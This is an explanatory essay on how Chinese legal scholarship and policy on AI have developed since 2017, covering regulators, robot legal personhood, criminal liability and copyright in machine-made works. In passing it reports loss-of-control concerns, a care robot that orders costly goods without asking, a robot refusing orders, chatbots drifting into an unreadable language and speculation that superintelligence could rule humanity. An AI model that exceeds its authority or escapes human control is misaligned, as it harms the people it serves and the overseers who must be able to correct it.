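# How Chinese legal and academic debate on AI risk has changed since 2017

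## How does legal scholarship on AI reach policy in China?

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of the Plan concerns research, industry and talent, but near the end the State Council called for studies of civil and criminal responsibility for AI, a system of traceability and accountability, and clarity about the "legal subject" of AI (人工智能法律主体) and its rights, duties and responsibilities. A legal subject is an entity that can hold rights and duties in its own name, such as a human being or a company. English readers can easily miss this last request because DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) translates the term as "the main body of AI".

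The Chinese phrase is also ambiguous. It could be a request to decide whether an AI system is itself a legal subject, or only which person or company is responsible for it. The second reading is at least as natural, since the phrase comes directly after the words on accountability. But the first question had already been raised in March 2017, four months before the Plan, when a commentator in the *Beijing Youth Daily* (北京青年报, 2017) asked for clear criteria on whether AI can become a legal subject. Legal scholars soon began to debate robot personhood seriously in law journals.

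In the same document, the State Council also said it wanted AI development to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", and it asked for early-warning and testing systems. It listed "robot alienation" (机器人异化) among the problems that countries should study together. It did not define the term, which suggests machines escaping their makers' purposes. It expected the first regulations in some areas by 2020, an initial body of AI law and a capacity for "security assessment and control" by 2025, and a fuller legal system by 2030. Both themes were therefore official concerns from the start, so the question is why scholars and officials increasingly focused on one of them.

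### Who makes the rules

A proposal's chances of adoption in China depend a good deal on what kind of document it requires. The ranking below comes mostly from the National People's Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), which sets out how to make statutes and lower-ranking rules. *China's Normative Systems for Responsible AI* (Shen and Liu, 2022) describes the two non-binding kinds at the bottom.

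| Kind of text | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The National People's Congress (the legislature, which meets in full once a year) or its Standing Committee | Binding, and inferior only to the Constitution |
| Administrative regulation | The State Council | Binding, but must not contradict a statute |
| Departmental rule | Ministries and other central agencies, often several together | Binding, but must carry out a statute or a State Council regulation, decision or order |
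| Standard | Government agencies, industry groups or companies | Voluntary in principle, unless a law or regulator requires it |
| Policy document or statement of principles | Party bodies, the State Council, ministries, expert committees | No legal force of its own |

This ranking matters a lot for the personhood debate because, under Article 11 of the Legislation Law, only a statute can settle "the basic civil system". That almost certainly includes the question of who counts as a person in law. The legislature can delegate this power to the State Council, normally for no more than five years, but a ministry could not make a robot a legal person even if every law professor in China supported it. A duty to label or test an AI product is much easier to create, because a departmental rule is often enough if a higher-ranking text provides a basis for the duty.

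Departmental rules also tend to be quicker to make than statutes. Once on the legislature's agenda, a bill normally goes through three readings, which take six to fourteen months according to NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature. The rules on recommendation algorithms, China's first major binding rules on algorithms, went from public draft to signature in about four months in 2021. The rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated images, sound and text) took ten months in 2022.

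The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), founded in 2014 to control online content, was the agency behind both. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, calls it "one organization with two nameplates" because it is part of the Communist Party's bureaucracy and also has a government identity. Party and state overlap throughout the system, and Article 3 of the Legislation Law places all legislation under the Party's leadership.

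TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, handles most of the technical detail. According to SESEC (2024), the Seconded European Standardisation Expert in China, TC260 works under the CAC, the Standardization Administration and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its formally voluntary standards can be compulsory in practice. Alex Colville points out in a 2025 article for the China Media Project that a company must file its model with the CAC and meet the agency's standards before legally launching it in China.

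Policy documents have little legal force but a strong effect in practice. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee published an outline on building a "rule-of-law-based society", the first Party policy document to call specifically for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Binding rules on both followed within two years.

### How scholars get a hearing

The fullest account of how ideas enter China's AI regulations is *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Sheehan broke finished regulations into their terms and requirements and looked for the source of each. He calls the process he found a "policy funnel", with four layers. First, an event such as the release of ChatGPT creates a problem. Xi Jinping's priorities and Party ideology then determine what kind of problem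 it is and which solutions are ruled out. Scholars, journalists, think tanks and company lobbyists argue over solutions in what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas", and finally the bureaucracies write the rules. Proposals move back and forth between these layers.

In Sheehan's account, Xi sets a direction and leaves the drafting to others. Sheehan found no sign in state media that Xi personally directed the AI rules, and many of their provisions originated with academics or think tanks. The CAC writes the first drafts, often with help from experts at institutes under other ministries, and then brings in those ministries as co-signatories. The scholars Sheehan names as prominent include Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University.

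Scholars sometimes draft policy texts themselves. Under Article 57 of the Legislation Law, the drafters of a technical statute may invite experts to take part, or entrust the whole draft to them or to a research institution. The Ministry of Science and Technology took a similar approach to soft law. In early 2019 it invited scholars of public administration, computer science and ethics onto an expert committee (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会). After collecting suggestions online, holding repeated expert discussions and consulting outside parties, the committee published its *新一代人工智能治理原则* (*Governance Principles for New Generation AI*) that June. One of the eight principles is that AI should be safe and controllable.

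Commissioned research is less visible and probably more common. Shen and Liu, both law scholars, give an unusually direct account of it. Their chapter mentions a 2021 project for the Ministry of Science and Technology on the main legislative questions about AI, a research task on facial recognition for the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, and a talk on AI legislation at a symposium of the national political advisory body in December 2020. There was demand for such work. Deputies proposed AI bills in 2018, 2019 and 2021, and the authorities mostly responded by turning them into research topics. In its 2020 work plan, the Standing Committee spoke of using research institutions and think tanks as an "external brain". The 2023 amendments made this kind of subject a standing priority by directing the legislature to plan for laws in "emerging" fields, which NPC Observer's *NPC 2023*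 (2023) takes to include AI.

Public consultation also gives people outside government a chance to influence policy. The legislature normally publishes a bill for at least thirty days of comment, and it must call a meeting of experts if the bill raises specialised questions that need a feasibility assessment. The CAC consults on its own rules too. Its April 2023 draft on generative AI would have required training data and outputs to be "true and accurate", which no developer of language models could guarantee. Scholars and companies debated the draft publicly, and the final version was much less restrictive. It is unclear how much the scholars contributed to this change, because the companies wanted it at least as much.

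The press carries the Party's priorities to scholars, and it can also carry scholars' research to policymakers. The Party uses its own newspapers to tell officials and businesses what it cares about. In September 2017 the website of the *People's Daily*, the Party's flagship paper, published three articles in three days against recommendation algorithms, aimed chiefly at the news app Toutiao. Within months the CAC had summoned the app's managers and then ordered app stores to block downloads for three weeks, and the binding rules followed in 2021. Scholars learn from such a series which subjects have become urgent. Research on delivery platforms shows influence in the other direction. Chinese sociologists had studied how the platforms' algorithms pushed riders into danger, and a magazine article in 2020 drew on their work and caused a public outcry. Within a year the CAC had written protections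 for such workers into its draft rules on algorithms.

That last case is the best documented example of scholarship reaching a rule, and it began with sociologists and needed a scandal. Sheehan's method also favors ideas that succeeded, because he starts from finished regulations and has no count of the ideas that never reached a rule. The funnel has been a weaker guide to timing. In 2023 Sheehan thought that a draft of a national AI law could appear in late 2023 or 2024, but at the end of 2026 China still has no such law. His evidence supports the claim that academics can shape the details of a rule once officials want one, but it gives much less reason to think that a law-journal article can persuade officials to regulate.

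### What a published article is evidence of

If a law professor wrote in 2019 that AI must be safe and controllable, readers could rarely tell why from the article alone. She may well have believed it, but she may also have been repeating a phrase Xi had used at a Politburo study session in October 2018, or working on a grant from a ministry that had asked for studies of the subject.

The influence of funding is hard to correct for because it affects scholars' choice of topic more than their conclusions. The 2017 Plan called for legal research, among other things, and some of the articles that followed must be a response to it. The same is true of later work on legislation. The team behind one well-known draft AI law, which appears in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), was running a "major national condition research project" of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state institution.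 A rise in articles on a theme therefore partly reflects official demand for it.

Limits on speech affect what authors conclude. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three leading AI researchers, explains that experts who know the system will generally keep quiet about beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, and that a prominent person sometimes delivers a message on instruction. It adds that specialists have considerable room to say what they think when the leadership has not yet settled on a position. Sheehan likewise found the debate on AI regulation unusually lively by Chinese standards, perhaps because the questions were technical and new and no ministry had spent decades defending its authority over them. He contrasts this with public discussion of Taiwan's status, which is kept within extremely narrow bounds.

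A view that an author published before the leadership adopted it is therefore better evidence of conviction than the same view a year later. Open disagreement is better evidence still, since it is unlikely that anyone instructed both sides. A forum by Yang (杨), Zhang (张) and colleagues (2024) in the Beihang University journal *人工智能法* (*AI Law*) included contributors from law schools, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and a think tank under the industry ministry. The editors observed that most scholars now wanted faster AI legislation but still disagreed about its aims, structure and specific rules, and this disagreement looks genuine. The absence of an opinion from the journals proves very little, because people who hold it may have thought it unwise to publish.

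The essay on the three scientists cites mostly Chinese-language statements, many of them from speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. It therefore gives good reason to doubt that Chinese talk of AI safety is a show for foreigners, as some foreign readers suspect. Its author does think that some experts speak up mainly to look farsighted, especially those who came to the subject recently and have little of substance to add. But influence depends less on sincerity than one might expect, since a paper that a ministry commissioned and read can shape a rule whatever its author privately thought.

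### One word for safety and security

Even a frank statement can be hard to interpret, because the Chinese word 安全 (anquan) covers both safety, meaning protection from accidents, and security, meaning protection from threats, including threats to the state. Translators do not choose between the two English words consistently. In its version of the 2017 Plan, DigiChina translates 安全监管 as "safety supervision" in one paragraph and "security supervision" in a heading shortly afterwards. When TC260 held a week of meetings in Zhuhai in spring 2026, SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) carried the headline "AI Safety Takes Center Stage", while the web version, SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026), had "AI Security" in the same place.

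Western researchers, Sheehan among them, have argued that Chinese policy documents on AI anquan now cover the dangers that worry experts abroad. Colville, in an article for the China Media Project, warns against making too much of this. In a 2025 standard for generative AI that lists 31 risks, he found violations of "core socialist values" at the top, among them "undermining national unity". The two observations are compatible, because anquan can cover both a test for help with weapons and a test for unwelcome answers about Taiwan. A Chinese official who promises AI anquan may sincerely mean both. Only the specific tests and duties in a text show which kind of protection is intended.

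Frontier risk is a narrower idea. It means the danger of very large harm from the most capable general-purpose models, either because people misuse them or because humans lose control of them. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the American standards institute, gives advanced cybersecurity and biological threats as examples. The State Council had no term for this in 2017. Loss of control (失控), meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a system, entered Chinese standards work fairly early. Shen and Liu report that in November 2020 TC260 published a draft guide to AI ethics with "out-of-control risk" first in a list of five, defined as AI going beyond what its developers, designers and deployers had planned, understood or could control. That definition covers both a faulty warehouse robot and a model more capable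 than any human, so the phrase's appearance in a Chinese text does not by itself show that the writers were thinking of catastrophe.

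## Could a robot be a legal person?

Chinese law already treats companies as legal persons. A company can own property, sign contracts and pay damages in its own name, although it has no mind or body. Between 2017 and 2019, Chinese law journals carried a long debate over whether a robot, or an AI system without a body, could have the same standing. As a legal person, it might own property, hold the copyright in what it made and answer for its own mistakes, which would otherwise always be the responsibility of some human or company.

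Most contributors started from the same few events abroad. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider whether the most sophisticated autonomous robots might one day be "electronic persons" who must make good the damage they cause. That October Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a talking humanoid robot. These events are weak legal precedents, because the Parliament had only asked the Commission to weigh a range of options and, as Shi Guanbin (2019) notes in *人工智能民事主体资格论* (*On the Civil Subject Status of AI*), Sophia's developers had planned its apparent intelligence in advance. In China, the State Council had also asked in July 2017 for clarity about AI's "legal subject". Liu Yanhong (2019), who attacked the whole field in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判*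 (*A Critique of Anti-Intellectualism in AI Legal Research*), suspected that this request had helped cause the surge of writing on AI in criminal law.

### The case for some kind of personhood

In 2017, Yuan Zeng made one of the first detailed proposals for AI legal personality, in the Shanghai journal *Oriental Law* (东方法学). Sun Zhanli's *智能机器人法律人格问题论析* (*An Analysis of the Legal Personality of Intelligent Robots*, 2018) summarises it. Yuan argued that AI should have legal personality because it can act independently and is therefore fit to hold rights and bear duties. But because AI can bear the consequences of its acts only to a limited extent, Yuan held that its personality must be limited, with special liability rules. Yuan also wanted compulsory liability insurance, a human-centred system of supervision and faster work on an "AI Development Law".

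The first step is the weak one, because a dog also acts independently and no legal system makes it a person for that reason. Yuan later seems to have found a stronger argument. In *基于功能性视角的人工智能法律人格再审视* (*Revisiting the Legal Personality of AI from the Functional Perspective*), which the journal received in October 2018, Yuan (2020) treats legal personality as a practical device that the law grants when it solves a problem, as it did with companies. Yuan's first rule for assigning liability is now "piercing the AI veil", a phrase adapted from company law, where courts occasionally "pierce the corporate veil" and make shareholders pay a company's debts. If what is an exception for companies is the first rule for AI, the robot's separate liability may have little practical effect.

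Guo Shaofei (2018) went further in *“电子人”法律主体论* (*The Electronic Person as a Legal Subject*). Guo defines an electronic person (电子人) as an autonomous machine or system that is built with electronic technology and has features of human intelligence. Guo considers the word "robot" unsuitable because many robots are not intelligent and much AI has no mechanical body. A cash machine is not an electronic person under this definition, because it only follows steps that people have fixed in advance.

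One of Guo's arguments draws on examples from practice. Besides the Parliament and Sophia, Guo cites Paro, a Japanese robot seal for the elderly, which received a household registration in 2010 with its inventor entered as the father, and a 2016 letter in which the American road safety regulator accepted that Google's self-driving system could count as a "driver". Guo saw a trend in these examples, but the regulator was only interpreting vehicle safety standards, and a driver in that sense does not own property or owe money. Guo's historical argument is better. The law has at various times treated animals and lifeless things as legal subjects and denied that status to some humans, so the category can clearly change.

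Most critics would reject the philosophical part of Guo's argument. Guo holds that existing legal subjects rest on three elements (an entity, capacities and a moral element) and that electronic persons have all three, at least in rudimentary form. A driverless car waits at red lights and avoids pedestrians, which Guo takes as evidence of perception, judgement and decision much like a human driver's. Guo does not think it matters much whether the car knows that it is conscious, because we can only judge minds by behaviour. Guo also argues on practical grounds that developers would sink into an endless "whirlpool of responsibility" if they had to answer for every moral choice a car makes in an emergency. Guo would count the algorithm as part of the electronic person, which would then answer for its own decisions, while the humans behind it would be liable only indirectly and within limits.

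Sun would change the law in stages as AI advances. For now, Sun regards AI as a tool and thinks lawyers should stretch existing law as far as possible before writing new law. When robots are no longer wholly under human control, the law might give them particular rights, such as copyright in a poem, which would in effect put the poem in the public domain. If AI reaches human level, Sun argues, the law will have to grant it personality by legal fiction, which means treating something as true for a particular purpose although everyone knows it is not. Sun's conditions for personality are autonomous consciousness and the ability to express an intention. But Sun also doubts whether human consciousness is a fair standard for a machine, and suggests asking how "humanised" the robot is. That test is even vaguer, and it's hard to see how a court would apply it.

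*论机器人的法律人格* (*The Legal Personality of Robots*, 2018), an article in Shanghai University's social science journal, proposed that AI remain an object in principle, but that the law could treat it as a subject in specified situations through a legal fiction. The advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require settling what a robot is.

All these schemes face the question of money. A person who must pay damages needs something to pay with, and a robot comes out of the factory with nothing. Shi, a law professor at Hainan University, offered the most concrete answer. A new company has registered capital, so a new robot should have compulsory insurance, and the insured sum would serve as its initial assets. The rest of the scheme works like this:

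- The robot is a new kind of civil subject with restricted rights, but it also remains property. Its owner holds whatever it earns and may dispose of it.
- If the robot harms someone, its earnings become available for compensation. The insurance pays first, however, in order to protect the people who invested in the robot.
- After a payout the owner may insure the robot again. If insurers refuse, the robot must withdraw from civil activity, and an owner who lets it carry on uninsured is jointly liable for everything that follows.

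Shi worked out how robots could be legal persons but did not recommend making them so yet. Shi considered personhood possible in theory and workable in legislation, but not urgent, because existing law could still handle self-driving accidents and machine-made works. Legislators, in Shi's view, should choose whatever best served human interests.

### The reply: closer to chimpanzees than to companies

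The fullest reply was *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思* (*Jurisprudential Reflections on the Legal Subject Status of AI Agents*), published in issue 4 of *Oriental Law*. In it, Feng Jie (2019), a lecturer at Tianjin University of Commerce, argued that a legal subject must meet two conditions. It must in fact have the will to exercise rights and perform duties, meaning it can be aware of them and choose or correct its conduct accordingly. The law must also have good reason to give it the legal capacity to hold them. The first condition is not sufficient, since slaves had wills but slave-owning societies still denied them legal capacity as a matter of policy.

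Companies can be legal persons even though they have no will, but Feng distinguishes them from robots because a company is a collection of humans. When a company signs a lease, a human officer signs it, and the law attributes the act to the company. The company's members bear its duties and debts, up to the limit of the common assets. A robot is not made up of humans, and no human officer acts for it. If the law attributes a robot's conduct to anyone, it attributes it to the people responsible for the robot.

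Feng sees robots as more like animals. Feng's example is the chimpanzee, which can recognise itself in a mirror and learn from experience. If a keeper hits a chimpanzee for stealing a banana, it learns that stealing leads to blows, but not that stealing is wrong. Feng thinks even an advanced robot has only this sort of knowledge, because its programming links one act to a permission and another to a penalty, without any idea of "ought". In 2015 a New York court refused to treat two chimpanzees as persons, partly because they could not bear legal duties, and Feng would apply the same reasoning to robots.

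Shi points out, against other opponents of personhood, that every legal system treats humans without any capacity for civil acts as persons. An infant understands "ought" no better than a chimpanzee does. Feng could reply that a guardian acts for the infant, as an officer acts for a company. But a legislature could also appoint someone to act for a robot. Robots have no such representative under current law, but that can't show they are unfit for personhood.

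The question therefore depends largely on Feng's second condition, whether there is any reason to give robots legal capacity. Feng lists the ways to compensate a victim: the owner, manufacturer or user can pay; they can set up a compensation fund, which would itself be a legal person; or the law can require insurance, as it does for cars. None of these requires the robot to be a legal person. This is a strong objection to Shi's scheme in particular, because the insurance meant to give the robot its assets would compensate the victim just as well if the robot were an object. Shi more or less concedes this by calling personhood only one of several options.

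Legal personhood could limit what humans owe for the harm a robot causes. Feng shows why this is unattractive with the example of a pet that bites a passer-by. If the owner had set aside a sum as the pet's "independent property" and told the victim to claim only from that, we would say the owner was evading liability. Guo sees a similar limit as an incentive to develop AI. It seems to me that the disagreement is about whether the makers or the victims of a new industry should bear its losses, which a theory of consciousness can't settle.

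### A care robot that overspends

Guo gives the example of a care robot that notices household supplies are running low and orders more without asking. The goods are high quality but expensive, and the patient thinks they are a waste of money. Guo argues that if the robot is legally an object, the patient has to accept all the consequences, trusts the robot less and spends more effort watching it. Treating the robot as an electronic person would let it act as the patient's agent under the ordinary rules of agency, which Guo argues would lower total transaction costs.

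Guo did not work out who would pay, and the other authors did not discuss the case. The table shows how their rules would apply to it, assuming the patient owns the robot.

| Theory | Who is bound to the shop? | Who pays, and from what? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool or product (Feng) | The patient | The patient, from personal savings, with a possible claim on the manufacturer if a defect caused the order |
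| Electronic person (Guo) | The patient, if the robot stayed within its authority; otherwise possibly the robot | The patient in the first case; in the second the robot, which has no money unless somebody has provided it |
| Limited personality (Yuan) | Probably the robot | The people behind the "veil", since liability insurance would not normally cover a shopping bill |
| Insured civil subject (Shi) | The robot, if its restricted rights include buying goods | In practice the owner, who holds the robot's earnings; the insurance is there for harm to others |

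Sun's timetable gives the same answer as the tool theory for today's robots and leaves the rest to a future legal fiction.

The patient usually ends up paying whichever theory we choose. Treating the robot as an agent helps the patient only if the robot exceeded its authority, say by ignoring a spending limit, and the patient refuses to approve the purchase afterwards. The loss then falls on the shop, which has a claim against a penniless robot and will want to check the next robot's authority before selling to it. That check is also a transaction cost. Guo admits that some transactions would be void or voidable and expects the savings to be much larger, but gives no figures. A spending limit in the robot's software that it could not override would protect the patient more cheaply than creating a new kind of legal person.

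### Can a machine commit a crime?

Insurance does not help in criminal law, where the question is whom to blame. Liu Xianquan of the East China University of Political Science and Law was the best-known advocate of blaming the machine. Liu makes the argument at length in *人工知能時代における刑事責任の変遷* (*Changes in Criminal Responsibility in the Age of AI*, 2021), a Japanese translation of an article that cites web pages visited in December 2018.

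Liu Xianquan divides the history of robots into an ordinary "yesterday", a weak-AI "today" and a strong-AI "tomorrow". Criminal responsibility depends on the ability to discern what one is doing and the ability to control it. Liu Xianquan argues that as machines gain these abilities, human will plays a smaller part in what they do, and responsibility should shift towards the machines. On this view, even a cash machine is slightly human because it can recognise a password. A thief who uses someone else's card therefore deceives the machine and commits fraud, while one who exploits a mechanical fault commits theft. Liu Xianquan puts the "human" share at 10 to 30 per cent for ordinary robots and perhaps 50 to 70 per cent for weak AI, but shows no method for reaching these percentages, which are best read as a figure of speech.

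For weak AI, the answers are conventional. The machine has no will of its own, so its developers and users are responsible for intentional or negligent crimes. If a developer builds a robot solely to commit crimes and the user knows this, both are guilty of an intentional offence. If a self-driving car breaks traffic rules, a passenger who did not interfere is not to blame, but the designer may be if they had a legal duty to make the car obey those rules. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it is an accident and nobody is guilty.

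Liu Xianquan and Hu Hejia made the controversial claim in a 2018 article that a robot with strong AI should itself bear criminal responsibility if it has developed its own consciousness and will through deep learning and does something seriously harmful outside the scope of its programming. Both conditions are necessary because a robot that merely malfunctions also acts outside its programming, but without deciding to. Ye Liangfang (2019), a law professor at Zhejiang University, quotes the claim in order to attack it in *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* (*Is AI a Qualified Subject of Criminal Responsibility?*).

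Ye complains that most opponents of legal personhood for AI failed to answer Liu Xianquan's argument. They pointed out that present AI has no will, which Liu never denied, and many allowed that future AI might qualify as a legal person. Ye wants a "thorough denial" that would hold for all time, and gives three reasons for it.

Ye's first argument concerns knowledge. AlphaGo won at a single game by heavy computation on large amounts of data, while human thinking relies on common sense that a child picks up over many years. Ye argued that programmers could never list all of this common sense because the number of combinations grows too quickly. He concluded that machines would stay good at separate tasks but could only copy old knowledge and could not, even in theory, discover anything new. Progress in AI since 2019 has contradicted this argument.

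Ye's second reason is that a machine cannot have free will, because it will not become conscious on its own and engineers cannot make it conscious. Ye argues that the brain is too complex to copy and that machine learning is only calculation. Even if scientists came to understand consciousness, Ye thinks they could not transfer it to silicon, since human consciousness develops as a person grows up among other people. This may be right, but Ye mostly asserts it, and the fact that human minds develop this way does not show that no mind could develop differently.

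The third reason, which is about punishment, is I think the strongest of the three in that it depends on the fewest predictions about technology.

Punishment deters because the pain it causes outweighs the pleasure of the crime. A machine that feels neither pleasure nor fear cannot be deterred by the penalties that supporters had suggested, such as deleting its data, rewriting its program or destroying it. These measures might well stop the machine from doing more harm, but only in the way a product recall does. Medieval European courts tried rats and pigs, and Ye regards the end of that practice as progress. Fining a company differs from punishing a machine because the company's human shareholders feel the loss and have a reason to manage the company better.

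Liu Xianquan's position could still hold for a machine that really had a will and could suffer, because Ye's argument about punishment would no longer apply to it. Neither author offered a test that a court could use to decide when a machine had met those conditions. The dispute continued with Wu Yisen (2025), who proposed in *人工智能犯罪归责的行为主体论路径* (*The Behavioral Subject Theory Approach to Liability Attribution for AI-Related Crimes*) that AI could be the actor in a crime without having criminal capacity.

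### What both sides said about danger

These authors were concerned with safety as well as robot rights. Yuan's 2017 proposal was meant to keep AI developing "within a controllable range". Guo wrote in 2018 that the autonomy of AI brings unpredictability and a risk of loss of control (失控), and argued that treating AI as an electronic person would be a better response than treating it as an object. Guo left open the possibility of giving human-level AI a status short of full independence, under the "ultimate control" of humans. Guo also said that a superintelligence might rule humanity, but set the subject aside because the technology was too far off.

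Sun came closest to making human control the legal test. That control could be complete, partial or absent, and Sun thought some systems had already escaped it to a degree. Sun's evidence was uneven. It included a robot at Tufts University that could refuse orders and two Facebook chatbots that began using a language people could not follow, but also a story, probably an urban legend, about a chess computer electrocuting a Soviet champion in 1989. Sun concluded, more carefully, that lawyers need not be certain of a danger before they start to study it.

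Opponents of personhood also had reasons to discuss control. Wu Handong, whose 2017 article Sun summarises, wanted safety (安全) at the centre of AI law, along with ethical rules and technical controls on risk. Wu denied personhood to robots that humans control. Sun inferred that a robot outside human control might then qualify, which would reward what safety rules are meant to prevent. Hao Tiechuan was less worried, comparing AI to the Monkey King in the novel *Journey to the West* and humans to the Buddha who keeps him in check, since people can both make and destroy AI.

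Feng opened with accidents, including at least 144 deaths linked to surgical robots in the United States between 2000 and 2013. Feng was as bleak about superintelligence as anyone in the debate, writing that its arrival would mark the start of humanity's gradual disappearance. But Feng based no policy proposals on this prediction and returned to the robots of the near future. Shi thought it foolish for humans even to try to write laws for machines with independent minds.

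Ye alone dismissed the danger of a takeover outright. Ye also accused optimists about strong AI of contradicting themselves. They expect machines to surpass human intelligence and make their own decisions, yet they believe that humans will stay in charge because they can always cut the power. For Ye, a machine that we can switch off has no free will. That does not follow, because a prisoner still has a will even though a guard can stop him. But Ye took ordinary technical risk seriously, and wanted some areas of AI research closed off altogether, as human cloning is.

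Liu Xianquan, the scholar most willing to prosecute a robot, gave the longest list of dangers. It covers military AI, terrorists with autonomous weapons, self-driving crashes, market manipulation and the theft of personal data. Liu mentioned the use of AI to research weapons of mass destruction only to say that existing criminal law could deal with it. Liu wanted engineers to write human moral rules into robots, and the state to vet AI developers and the content of their research, but still thought the law should put encouraging AI ahead of restricting it.

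Those duties fall on people, so imposing them doesn't require deciding whether a machine can be a person. Ye likewise wanted clear duties for everyone from the designer of a self-driving car to its user. Yu Chong (2019), in *刑事合规视野下人工智能的刑法评价进路* (*AI in Criminal Law from the Perspective of Criminal Compliance*), thought criminal lawyers had spent too long on science-fiction scenarios. Yu wanted them to judge developers' conduct and to prevent harm by requiring explainable algorithms and data that people can inspect.

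## Who owns what a machine creates?

Supporters of robot personhood drew one of their more practical arguments from copyright. By early 2018 Microsoft's chatbot Xiaoice (小冰) had a published book of poems, and a Tencent program could write a news story in minutes. Anyone could copy such texts for free if nobody owned them, but recognizing the program as their author seemed to require giving it the legal capacity to own something.

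A copyright claim in China requires that the thing copied be a "work" (作品) and that the claimant be its author or have acquired rights from the author. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court quoted the statutory definitions of both terms. A work is an original "intellectual achievement" in literature, art or science that can be expressed in a certain form. Its author is the human who creates it. A company also counts as the author if it organises the work's creation, the work represents the company's will and the company takes responsibility for it.

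The definition of a work depends on originality (独创性). The implementing regulations mention this term but do not define it, as Li Weimin (2018) notes in *人工智能智力成果在著作权法的正确定性* (*The Correct Characterisation of AI's Intellectual Achievements in Copyright Law*). On the usual reading, the author must have made the work independently and put at least a little creativity into it. The work need not be new, so if two people independently write the same poem, each owns a copyright.

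### The finished poem or the way it came about

Four of the main early articles appeared in a single 2017 issue of *Law Science* (法律科学), the journal of Northwest University of Political Science and Law. One was by Wang Qian, the best-known opponent of copyright protection for machine output. In Li Weimin's account, Wang argued that even if a machine's output looks like a human work, we have to examine how it was made. Wang held that the AI of the time applied algorithms, rules and templates, which left no room for an author's personality, so its output was not a work. Opponents of protection often argued that several equally skilled painters copying one photograph will produce different pictures, while a machine given the same material will produce the same picture every time.

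Wang added that if the machine's operator hides the process and signs the result, the law will presume the operator is the author, and the text will in practice be protected by copyright until someone proves where it came from. Li Weimin called this a contradiction, since a child exists whether or not anyone discloses its parents. But Wang was describing what a court would find on incomplete evidence, not what the text is. A stronger objection is that Wang's rule rewards people for concealing their use of AI.

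Yi Jiming, in the same issue, wanted an objective test based only on the finished product. Wu Handong also thought that content a robot completed independently could be a work, though he doubted that a robot could be a legal person. Li Weimin defended the objective test by arguing that copyright protects expression, not the process behind it. That is true, but a court can use the process as evidence without protecting it. In *论著作权法中作品独创性的判断方法* (*How to Judge the Originality of Works in Copyright Law*), Wan Yong and Li Yalan (2025) object that if the process were irrelevant, nobody could explain why two people who independently write the same text both have rights.

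Yi would assign the rights according to any contract between the machine's investor, designer, owner and user, and otherwise give them to the owner. Li Weimin replied that a contract could not settle everything, because Chinese law does not let an author transfer moral rights, such as the right to be named.

A third solution was a neighbouring right (邻接权), the narrower protection that copyright law gives to performers and record producers, who are not authors. Such a right could reward investment without anyone having to find an author, but the legislature would probably have to create it. Shi Guanbin (2018) reports in *论智能机器人创作物的著作权保护* (*Copyright Protection for the Creations of Intelligent Robots*) that Yi treated the machine's output as an adaptation of its designer's copyright, with features of a neighbouring right.

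### Why Shi did not need a robot author

Shi, who also designed the insured robot described above, thought the law should protect machine output because free copying would discourage investment in AI. Output passed Shi's version of the objective test if it had not existed before. The test is stricter than ordinary copyright law in requiring novelty, but otherwise much looser, because a page of random letters would pass.

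The more lasting part of the article is Shi's argument that protection does not depend on whether the robot is a person. In Shi's view, if the robot is not a person, it is a tool, and the human behind it creates the work indirectly. Shi called this a "dominated act" (支配性行为) and adapted the idea from the criminal-law rule that someone who commits a crime through another person is still the perpetrator. The robot's owner would normally hold the copyright, much as the owner of a tree owns its fruit. If someone else was using the robot in order to create, that user would hold the copyright instead. A contract could change either result.

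Even if the law made the robot a person, its owner would still hold the earnings, as in Shi's insurance scheme, so the money would go to a human or a company either way. Li Weimin was much keener on new kinds of legal subject, but under one of Li's proposals, which made the AI the "legal author" through a legal fiction, its human controller would still exercise the rights.

Shi also had foreign examples of copyright laws that don't require the computer to be a person. British law gives the copyright in a "computer-generated work" to the person who made the necessary arrangements for it, and Hong Kong, New Zealand, South Africa and India have similar provisions.

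### Two rulings in 2019

The first important case began with a report on film-industry lawsuits that Feilin, a Beijing law firm, published in September 2018. The next day, a copy without the firm's name or preface appeared on a platform run by the internet company Baidu. Feilin sued Baidu, which replied that a legal database, Wolters Kluwer, had generated the report automatically and that copyright protects only what humans create.

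According to the Beijing Internet Court's *Civil Judgment* in *Feilin v. Baidu*, the judges had the parties run the database's "visualization" function with search terms that Baidu supplied, and compared the results with Feilin's report. Apart from one sentence about which courts heard the most cases, the texts were completely different. The court concluded that the firm had written its own text, and that the text was a work under copyright law. The firm's charts were not, because anyone who puts the same data into a conventional chart gets the same chart.

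The court also considered who would own a report that the database itself had generated. It found some originality in such a report, but held that a work must come from a natural person. The developer had not chosen the search terms, and the user had only entered them, so neither was the author. Yet the report would not be free for everyone to use. The developer already earned fees from the software, while the user had paid for it and had a reason to circulate the result, so the court held that the user should have the "relevant rights and interests". The user could not sign as author, and the report should carry the software's logo.

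This is close to a neighbouring right, although the court did not use the term or say exactly what the interests were. The court also did not need to discuss the point to decide the case, since it had found that humans wrote the disputed text.

The second case concerned a stock-market report that Tencent published on 20 August 2018. Its program Dreamwriter had generated the article within two minutes of the market's close, and a note at the end said so. Another company, Yingxun, put the article on its website the same day. On 24 December 2019 the Nanshan District People's Court in Shenzhen held that the article was a work, according to a case summary from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO).

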